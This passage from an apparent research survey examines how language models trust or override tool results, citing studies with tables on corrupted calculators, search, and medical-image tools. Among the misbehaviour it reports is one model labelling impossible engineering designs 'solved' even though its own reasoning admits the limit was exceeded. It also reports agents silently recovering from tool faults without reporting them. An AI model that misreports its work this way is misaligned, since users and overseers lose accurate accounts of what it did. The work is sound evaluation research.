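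A developer with access to a model's hidden states can also adjust them while the model answers, so that it favours either its memory or the supplied text. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), adjusting them towards memory raised the share of answers based on memory from 15.9% to 86.5% on one set of conflicts, and adjusting them towards the text raised the share based on the text from 81.7% to 96.5%. The adjustment changes which source the model prefers, whether or not that source is right, so it has the same weakness as any fixed rule unless something else decides when to apply it.

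### Whether the source's label distorts the weight

How a result is presented can change how much weight a model gives it. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same values as snippets from a document search instead of tool outputs, Qwen repeated wrong values 35 points less often and right ones 25 points less often. Llama's rates fell by 11 and 12 points, so it relied on the snippets less by about the same amount whether the values were wrong or right.

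A model may also favour a source because of what it is called. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this by adapting experiments on people, including the one in which Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion. In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model gave the experts higher average ratings, by 5 to 31 points.

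The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, for a task such as forecasting heart disease or a student's performance. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When asked to bet $100 on one of the two, the models now favoured the algorithm, often even when it was the worse predictor. The table shows how often a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the published regressions.

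| Models | When the algorithm was better | When the human expert was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 78% | 31% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| Larger models, 2026 | over 99% | 96% |

When both predictors were called algorithms and had the same kind of track record, the 2024 models showed no consistent preference, so the labels seem to have caused the difference. A label can reasonably affect a first guess about reliability, but ten outcomes for each predictor should have outweighed it here.

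The 2026 rows come from a January rerun with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining advantage for algorithms in the bets fell just short of statistical significance. The stated preference had partly reversed. Experts and algorithms received similar average ratings, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert. Developers therefore should not assume that a current model has the bias found in 2024, and they can check by giving it the same track records with the labels swapped. The experiment tested which predictor a model would rely on in future, so it does not show how a model would treat a single result that contradicts its own answer.

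A source's label matters more when the source has no track record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. That ranking may be a sensible starting point, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse it. Under the weighting rule, a repeated claim deserves no extra weight unless the repetition comes from a source that could have made a different mistake. A harness that removes duplicate search results before the model reads them would prevent the simplest form of this error.

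## Correct tool results that models ignore or override

A model's answer may not reflect a tool result even when the result is correct and deserves full weight. Suppose the Bayes calculator returns 0.092 and the model still puts the chance of disease at 90%. The harness may have saved the output to a file that the model never opened. The model may also have read the figure and left it out, or argued that it must be wrong. In ToolFailBench, five of the seven models shown earlier ignored the returned value in under 6% of tasks, but the tool results were short and always in the context, so they were hard to miss.

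### Results the model never reads

Long tool outputs fill up a model's context and cost money to process, so many harnesses save them to a file and give the model only a pointer or a preview. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, measured how this affects accuracy using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Its reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Agents had to set up a simulation, run it and answer a multiple-choice question about one quantity, such as a pH value.

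In one condition, the harness put the report in the context, shortening it if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In another, the agent received a table of contents with line numbers and had to open the sections it wanted. Across 158 questions, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.2 drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy changed by less than a point for GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

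These totals don't show whether the agents ran worse simulations or made worse use of good ones. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rebuild and re-run all 11,007 simulator calls that the agents had made. They also searched everything that the agents had received. For each run on a question with a numerical answer, they asked three things:

1. Did any of the agent's simulations print the right value?
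2. If so, did that value reach the agent?
3. If it did, did the agent choose the matching option?

| Model | What the agent received | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Report | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Report | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
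| GPT-5.4 | Report | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

Multiplying the figures in a row gives the share of runs in which the agent computed, saw and used the right value. For GPT-5.2, this share fell from about 60% to 47%, mostly in the steps after the computation. GPT-5.4 lost results in the same way, but it also ran better simulations, so the loss did not show in its overall accuracy.

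An agent can have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits than its report gives. When the GPT models had only the report's table of contents, they opened no part of the report in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly read the second file instead. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was among the options, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file, truncated it to 2.750 and chose that option. In runs where the truncated value would match a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

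In many of these runs, the agent never read the report but did see the right value in another form. Less often, the agent never saw the value, usually because its own file recorded a different quantity. An error of 0.001 in a pH rarely matters outside a test whose options differ in the last digit. When the researchers counted answers with such small errors as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrank from 8.4 points to 2.8, but GPT-5.1's shrank only from 10.8 to 8.5. The habit could do more harm when the tool is meant to correct a bias. An agent that chooses which quantities to save from a statistical report might leave out the base rate, then read only its own extract.

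To confirm that the loss came from how the report was delivered, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 on 131 questions, each time just after its first successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report and three times with the table of contents instead. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source almost eliminated the problem. They opened it in at least 98% of runs, and when they saw the right value, they answered with it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 regained its earlier accuracy, GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below its own, and GPT-5.4 did about eight points better than with either original method. Putting reports in the context whenever they fit also helped. An instruction to round correctly did not help, since GPT-5.2 still cut off digits in 17 of 25 cases.

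### Results the model sees but does not act on

A model can also compute a decisive result, read it, and then ignore it in its answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, studied this with engineering problems, some of which had no solution. In one, a steel beam collapses at 1.701 times its reference load, and the problem asks what bending moment remains in the beam after the load is raised to 2.211 times the reference and then removed. No such value exists, because the beam would already have collapsed. In other problems, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed.

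The model had to give several quantities and label the whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not warn that some problems were impossible. Software that read only the label would therefore forward any impossible design the model had labeled "solved".

Twelve models did the task without a calculation tool. Only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 repeated it with Python, because the harnesses for the other companies' models could not restrict them to that one tool. The table shows how many impossible problems six of the models rejected. None of them rejected a solvable problem.

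| Model | Tool | Beams rejected (of 20) | Disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Python | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Python | 0 | 10 |

Gemini 4 Argon's low score on beams is mostly due to 15 calls that ended without an answer. It accepted only two impossible beams. Opus 5 accepted 19, including some loaded 10% or 30% beyond the point of collapse, although it calculated the limits accurately when asked for them separately.

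Access to Python made no detectable difference to either model. Opus 5 accepted 28 impossible problems with it, and in 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. In one case, the stated load factor was 2.273. The code printed two collapse limits, 2.251 if the weaker of the beam's two sections governs at the middle support and 2.307 if the stronger one does. In standard theory, the weaker section governs. Opus 5 used the stronger one, remarked that the other choice would make the question "unattainable", gave a bending moment of −12.91 and reported the problem as solved.

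That beam problem did not state which section governs, so Opus 5 may have picked the reading that allowed an answer. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the failures. When Yang and Wang added the rule to the original 20 impossible beams and ran them without Python, Opus 5 still accepted 15. In 13 of those replies, it said the load exceeded the limit.

The text of the replies often acknowledged problems that their labels did not reflect. Opus 5 acknowledged the violation in 15 of the 28 replies it wrote with Python, which would alert a careful human reader. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), found the same mismatch. Three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of these, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still labelled the original "solved".

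Opus 5 could judge whether a design was possible. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none of the 40 possible ones. It had accepted 21 of the same impossible designs when it had to give a full answer.

Opus 5 may have failed to reject some beam problems because doing so also meant withholding three other quantities that had valid answers. If so, it should have rejected fewer problems when more of the requested quantities were valid. Instead, it rejected 14 of 20 when only the impossible quantity was requested and 18 of 20 when three valid ones were requested too. Giving each quantity its own label raised rejections from 3 to 14 of 20 on the original beams but did not consistently help on new designs.

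Telling the models the conclusion worked better. Yang and Wang gave three models a reference sheet with the limit and a sentence stating whether the load or speed was above or below it. With one label for the whole reply, the models rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs. One of the three, GPT-6 Luna, also rejected at least half of the possible disks, as it did without the sheet. A tool could return the same kind of sentence along with its number. It would be safer for the harness to compare the two numbers and set the label.

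The strongest models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, hardly needed a tool, since they rejected every impossible design in the main test without one. They never had Python, so the experiment does not show how they treat a tool result that contradicts their own calculation.

Agents can also ignore information they were not looking for. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted solutions in agents' environments. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. This may overstate the failure, because an agent could reasonably regard such a command as cheating.

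Sometimes a model leaves out a result because it cannot work out what the result implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), seven models ran experiments on simulated networks of 20 genes to find a hidden fault. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, the models ran at least one in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of their diagnoses in those sessions were right. One model suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, yet the model still blamed G008 after 14 more experiments.

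Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete experimental records, with varying amounts of help. When the records included what each of two explanations predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right explanation in 88% to 100% of cases. When the models had to derive the predictions themselves, they chose correctly in 51% to 74% of cases. They could find the decisive result and compare it with a prediction, but they struggled to produce the prediction. To take over that step, a tool would have to calculate what each explanation predicts rather than only return more measurements.

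### Results the model argues against

In other cases, the model rejects the tool's result in favour of its own reasoning. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts in more than 32,000 solutions to maths problems. The solutions came from open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters that could write and run Python as they reasoned. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and a curve. The model's reasoning gave 18, its code returned the correct answer, 17, and the model answered 18.

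Another language model classified the solutions. Among those with wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's output, and in over half of these the model followed its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favor their own reasoning over the tool's output. But counting only wrong answers inflates the share of conflicts in which the model followed its own reasoning, because a model that adopts a correct tool result will usually answer correctly, and that conflict is then not counted.

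Suppose that a model has 1,000 conflicts with its tool and sides with the tool 80% of the time, whichever is right.

| Which was right | Conflicts | Wrong answers after siding with the tool | Wrong answers after siding with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool | 800 | 0 | 160 |
| Only the model's reasoning | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 170 |

This model favors its own answer over the tool's in 20% of all conflicts, but in 52% of those that end in a wrong answer (170 of 330). The audit's figure could therefore come from models that usually accept their tools' results, as most did in MemToC. Measuring how often models favor their own answers requires counting every conflict, including those that end in a right answer.

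Some prompts also told models they could override tool results. The prompt for the SimpleTIR models described the code's output as merely auxiliary and added, "you can choose to believe or not believe it."

Xu and colleagues use the term "Tool Ignored" for wrong answers given despite a correct tool result. These made up at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four test sets. For a model that gets 40% of problems wrong, fixing 15% of its errors would raise its accuracy by 6 percentage points. However, the model that classified the errors was told to check whether the code's output was correct, not whether the solver had argued against it, so some of these errors may have been oversights.

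Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its code to decide whether it should trust the output.

1. The harness pauses the model after it has written a block of code.
2. At each position in the code, the harness takes the probability of the token that the model considered most likely. It combines these n probabilities into a geometric mean, C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which a few uncertain tokens can pull down.
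3. If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence in the model's voice expressing confidence in the code and telling it to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning.

For a block of only three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80, C would be 0.92, so the harness would prompt the model to reconsider.

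The method raised the average accuracy of eight models on five maths test sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the models always trusted the code, or so high that they never did. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Xu and colleagues examined these thresholds on the same five test sets, which may slightly inflate the gains, but three models also improved on problems from a later competition.

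A model's confidence in its code is a poor safeguard against a biased formula, because the model could be fully confident in code that omits the base rate. The harness would then instruct it to believe the result.

### When an override is right

Under the weighting rule, a model should override a tool when the evidence about the item at hand makes its own answer more likely to be right than the tool's. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes such a case, in which a search returned the wrong value for an identifier that the model had remembered correctly, and the system calculated a wrong answer from that value. Yang and colleagues found agents that questioned a corrupted result and even stated the right answer in their reasoning, but still relied on the tool.

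A high override rate is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated a plausible but wrong tool result as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Without the second figure, a developer could mistake general suspicion for an ability to detect errors.

The log can show whether a model had grounds for a particular override. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) proposes a similar test for actions such as refunds. Before acting, the agent must have obtained supporting evidence about the same item. An agent that wants to refund one charge as a duplicate cannot justify this by checking a different charge, even if the amounts match. An override would pass this test if the log contained a specific reason to doubt that result, such as a wrong input, an outdated page or a conflicting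 source.

In the first medical test, for example, the disease affects 1 person in 100. If the model enters a prevalence of 0.1 by mistake, the calculator returns 0.526. The model should reject that result because the input was wrong, and call the calculator again. If the inputs are correct and the calculator returns 0.092, the model has no such reason to reject the result. Rejecting it on the grounds that a test detecting 90% of cases must give a higher figure repeats the error the calculator was supposed to correct.

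The log records what evidence the model had, but not why it looked for a fault. A model might check its inputs only when the result conflicts with its own estimate. A developer can test for this by replaying the conversation from the tool call with two different wrong values for the prevalence. Entering 0.1 gives 0.526, which conflicts with a biased estimate of 90%, while entering 0.5 gives 0.91, which appears to confirm it. Both values contradict the problem equally clearly. If the model usually corrects 0.1 but not 0.5, its bias is influencing which results it checks.

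## Tool results that models accept without checking

Models sometimes accept a tool's result without checking whether it is right or whether it answers the question. Even a correct result can mislead. For example, the Bayes calculator's 9% chance of disease after a positive test applies to a random member of a population in which 1 person in 100 has the disease. Patients who see a doctor because of symptoms are more likely to have it. If 1 in 5 of these patients has the disease, the same positive test means a 71% chance of having it.

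### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with a calculator's output already in the prompt. They corrupted the output by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. For example, an output of 25 on another problem could become 21, 205 or −25.

| Model | Best score without the calculator | With a working calculator | With a broken calculator |
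|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

The broken calculator made every model less accurate than it was alone, but the comparison exaggerates the damage. The best unaided scores came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, in most cases with five worked examples, while the calculator prompt had no examples. When the broken-calculator prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included examples, GPT-3.5 scored 87%, about as well as it did alone, so its earlier errors probably came mainly from copying the calculator's output without doing the calculation. The same prompt did not help Command-R, which scored 11%.

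A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's score from 23% to 53%, but again did not improve Command-R's. Models were often better at spotting a wrong output than at replacing it with the right answer. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were correct, it was right 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models rejected wrong outputs more often when more characters differed from the correct answer, and the numerical size of the error mattered much less. If a faulty Bayes calculator returned 0.92 instead of 0.092, these models could easily miss the tenfold error, because only one character would differ.

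### Faulty searches, summaries and code

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 newer models with three tools. The models answered 418 factual questions using a search engine. They wrote their own queries, but another model rewrote the real results to support a wrong answer. The models also summarised papers and novels with the help of a second language model, whose summaries each contained a false claim. Finally, they solved 300 arithmetic problems using a Python interpreter, and the harness changed every number in the output by up to a factor of two, flipping its sign in half of the problems.

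The wrong search answers varied in plausibility. A model searching for the name of the German chancellor might read that of a former chancellor (Olaf Scholz), an invented name (Teslan Fengrave) or the answer to an unrelated question (11). On average, the models adopted the plausible answers in 68.0% of runs, the invented ones in 36.9% and the unrelated ones in 12.6%.

The table shows how often models adopted plausible errors from each tool. The last two columns cover only items that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

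| Tool | Adopted, all items | Adopted, items the model got right alone | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21.3% to 76.4% |
| Assistant's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.1% to 49.0% |
| Python interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% to 60.2% |

Four OpenAI models solved between 85.2% and 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. When a tool gave them corrupted output on problems they could solve, they still adopted it 49.1% to 60.2% of the time.

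Some of this deference is reasonable. A real Python interpreter almost never makes arithmetic errors, so under the weighting rule a model that is right 90% of the time should usually accept the interpreter's answer. The prompt also told the models to use the interpreter. But even without knowing how reliable a search engine is, a model can tell that the German chancellor cannot be "11".

In a follow-up test, models answered four-option questions about long documents they had not read, using an assistant's reading report that contained one false claim. They adopted the claim on 91.9% of the questions they had answered correctly without a report. As in MemToC, some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since the models scored only 40.3% without a report. Correct reports raised their accuracy to 99.2%, which is a good reason to follow such reports.

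Models sometimes adopted a wrong result even when their reasoning pointed to a problem. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong Python output, their reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, though this count includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The reasoning also contained the right value in 73% and 64% of cases. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong value included a warning, and one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, wrote about two thirds of those warnings.

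The instruction to verify, described earlier, lowered average adoption in six models from 40.2% to 30.4% with Python, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% with search. Repeated calls also returned corrupted results, so these figures may understate the benefit of checking when only one source is wrong. Training models with DPO to resist wrong search results had a smaller effect. It lowered adoption in all three trained models, but by at most 4.7 points, and that largest reduction came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

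### Whether stronger models defer less

Stronger models still defer to wrong search results. On a set of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted a plausible wrong answer from the search results in 48.9% to 59.3% of the runs in which they received one. On questions they had answered correctly on their own, the rate was 33.3% to 40.0%. These are rough estimates from one run per question, and Sonnet 5's true rate on the questions it had answered correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

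Within a model family, the larger version usually adopted fewer wrong results. Gemma 4 31B adopted 22.5% of the assistant's false claims, compared with 61.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. However, the larger GPT-OSS model adopted slightly more wrong Python outputs than the smaller one (58.0% against 54.6%). Qwen3 adopted fewer wrong results with extended reasoning for all three tools. For the 235-billion-parameter model, the rate for wrong Python outputs fell from 37.9% to 19.2%.

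Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that more capable models deferred more to their tool. The agents assigned each research paper to one of 40 subjects, with help from a statistical predictor trained on the papers and the citations between them. Their answers matched the predictor's 60% of the time with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 97% with the 3B version and 98% with the 7B version.

For these agents, following the predictor was mostly sensible. Wang and Vemuri sorted the papers into three groups by how often linked papers shared their subject. Across the groups, the 7B agent was right on 16% to 42% of papers without a tool, while the predictor was right on 30% to 71%. The 1.5B agent usually lost accuracy when it departed from the predictor, and its accuracy ended up 12 to 28 points below the predictor's. The rise in agreement therefore partly reflects larger models using a helpful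 tool more competently.

However, the 7B agent usually neglected one way to check the prediction. The tool could also return a score meant to flag papers the predictor was likely to get wrong, and the agent could make up to six calls per paper. In 83% of cases it made only one call, which returned the predicted subject but not the score.

Wang and Vemuri estimate that deference lowered the 7B agent's accuracy by 12 to 22 points. They compare the agent using the predictor with a policy that picks, in hindsight, the best of three answers: the agent's answer with the predictor, with a tool that looked up the subjects of linked papers, or with no tool. This comparison counts lucky guesses as lost accuracy, and the agent with the predictor did not have the lookup tool. A rule that chose between the answers in advance, based on the linked papers' subjects, raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the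 group where those subjects usually matched, but lowered it in the other two groups, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) found the opposite trend in a small test. They asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding that contradicted the right answer, either from an image-analysis tool it had called or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

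| Model | Right from the image alone | Abandoned a right answer after the tool's false finding | Abandoned a right answer after the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The faulty tool made every model less accurate than it was without a tool, by 75.0 points for Haiku and 5.6 for Opus. Skill at reading the images does not explain why Opus resisted better, since Haiku was the most accurate without the tool. With only 13 to 18 usable cases per model, the order of the models is more informative than the exact rates. Sonnet 5's figure also makes it look more resistant than it was, because it didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases and so never saw the false finding in them. It abandoned its right answer in 37.5% of the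 8 cases where it called the tool.

Opus 5 may have resisted the false findings by ignoring the tool altogether. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. A model that does this is hard to mislead with a faulty tool but gains little from a good one. Opus 5 gave up 10 of its 13 right answers when the claim came from the supposed radiologist. Roy and colleagues can't tell whether the human source caused this, because that claim also arrived as ordinary text that the model had not requested.

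### Errors that arrive without a warning

Models notice a tool failure far more often when it comes with an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes an experiment in which six models did multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts and booking systems. In each faulty run, the harness introduced one of four types of fault. Three of them (a time-out, a missing tool and a renamed input) produced an explicit error. With the fourth, the tool returned a well-formed but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

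The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs, compared with 58.8% for wrong values and 26.8% for fault-free runs.

Three reasoning models were each paired with an ordinary counterpart. The reasoning models reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about as often as their counterparts. They may have noticed more faults than these figures suggest, because an agent that changed course without mentioning the fault counted as not having noticed it.

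Asking agents to check whether each result was what they expected made no detectable difference. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received this instruction, and their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In the calculator experiment, a more specific warning that the tool could be wrong helped several models, and those models had only one calculation to check.

The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated system. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, whereas two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. This comparison covers only the final state, so if an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the run can still count as recovered because the account is unchanged.

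*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also found that agents often recover without mentioning the error. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with working tools. Across 3,175 altered runs, 87.5% of those judged still reached the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice wrong evidence that read well.

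These recovery rates are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the agents had already answered every question correctly once and no later tool results were falsified. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. When an agent recovers without reporting the fault, the fault remains because nobody learns that the tool needs repair.

### Correct results that do not settle the question

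A program can verify that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40, however, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that takes the check as proof that the formula always gives a prime has misjudged the result, even though the tool made no error.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this mistake with 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient. In one, the model had to find a minimum. Without Python, it derived the answer step by step, but with Python, it searched numerically and reported the smallest value it found. Both answers were correct, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed that the second lacked a supporting argument.

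GPT-5 compared the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. It judged which of two solutions contained fewer errors and counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. The table shows four of the seven models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Right answers, without → with Python | Comparisons won by the solution without Python | Reference steps missing, without → with Python |
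|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% | 45.5% → 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% | 50.9% → 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% | 45.7% → 49.9% |
| Average of seven | 37.8% → 43.3% | 52.4% | 46.2% → 48.8% |

Python improved accuracy by 5.5 points on average, but the quality of the reasoning fell slightly. Claude Opus 4 was an exception, since the judge preferred its solutions with Python. The count of missing steps may also penalise a valid proof that takes a different route from the reference. Still, with Python, models consistently made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified inferences and unsupported assumptions.

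Solutions with more Python calls tended to be worse relative to the same model's solutions without tools, although harder problems may have required more calls. The researchers also read a sample of solutions, chosen because automatic measures had rated them poorly, and found that 54.3% used tool output in place of necessary reasoning. Because of how the sample was chosen, this percentage does not apply to all solutions.

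Two remedies had modest effects on GPT-4.1. With an added sentence telling it to treat code and its results only as hints, the judge preferred its new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. After GPT-4.1 was trained to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning, the judge preferred its new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose to 27.6%. However, a separate model that scored each step gave the trained model slightly lower scores than before.

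A numerical search may be a good choice when only the number matters. The lack of a supporting argument becomes a problem when someone has to rely on the conclusion beyond the cases the program checked.

### Why some studies find deference and others find overrides

The studies seem to disagree partly because they counted different cases. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which an image-analysis tool was wrong but the model's answer just before the call was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of them. *MetaRigor* (2026), which describes a system for combining medical studies, reports on eight calls to a calculator that rated the evidence. All eight ratings were correct, but the model changed four of them in its final output. In one, it changed "serious" to "not serious" after applying only one of the two required criteria.

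| Study | Task | Cases counted | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varlamov and colleagues | Recalling facts | Model right, tool wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Arithmetic with Python | Model right, tool wrong | Adopted the wrong result in 33.5% |
| *ToolGate* | Questions about images | Model right, tool wrong | Switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% |
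| Xu and colleagues | Long maths solutions | Wrong answers with a conflict | Followed their own reasoning in over half |
| *MetaRigor* | Rating medical evidence | Tool right | Changed the result in 4 of 8 |

A study that counts only cases where the model is right and the tool is wrong can reveal harmful deference but not harmful overrides. A study of correct tool results has the opposite limitation. As explained earlier, the maths audit's focus on wrong answers inflated its share of overrides. The same model could therefore appear to defer to tools too often in one study and override them too often in another.

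The form of the model's own answer probably matters too. In the tests of recalled facts, the model had answered in a separate run, so its answer was not in context when the tool result arrived. In the maths audit, the context contained a long derivation that pointed to a different answer, and the model had to continue from it. This fits the earlier finding that models stick to an answer more when they can see it. But seeing the answer is not enough to prevent deference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 could see its own answer and usually abandoned it.

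A model can also check some results more easily than others. It can redo a multiplication without a tool, but it can't work out who holds an office by reasoning. Muse Glimmer accepted 4.7% of wrong Python outputs on problems it could solve alone, compared with 59.1% of plausible wrong search results on questions it could answer.

Whether models use that ability depends on how they receive the result. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same corrupted calculations in three ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when they were presented as Python output, 3.8% when they were presented as background text in the prompt, and 1.8% when they were presented as information from the user. The three versions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the conversation was structured, so the label alone may not explain the gap. Presentation made little difference for search results, which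 the models adopted at least 75% of the time in all three versions.

The instructions given to models may have increased the difference between the studies' results. Yang and colleagues told models to use the Python interpreter, whereas one of the prompts in the maths audit told models that they could disbelieve its output.

Finally, the harm from a tool depends on how well supported the model's own answer is. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the harm was concentrated in cases where the model had stronger support for its answer than the tool could be expected to provide. When the model's answer was weakly supported, the same tendency to revise led to corrections. Making a model less likely to revise in every case would therefore protect some right answers but also prevent useful corrections, as happened when fine-tuning made Mistral less likely to accept its tools' results.

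## Deciding which steps to leave to the model

If a model calls its tool at the wrong times, gives it the wrong inputs or mishandles the result, a developer can have the harness make the call, fill in the inputs or copy the result into the answer instead. Each change prevents one kind of mistake, but it also removes the model's chance to skip a useless call or reject a wrong result. Whether the change is worthwhile depends mainly on how accurate the model is without the tool and how accurate the tool is.

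### What the harness can take over

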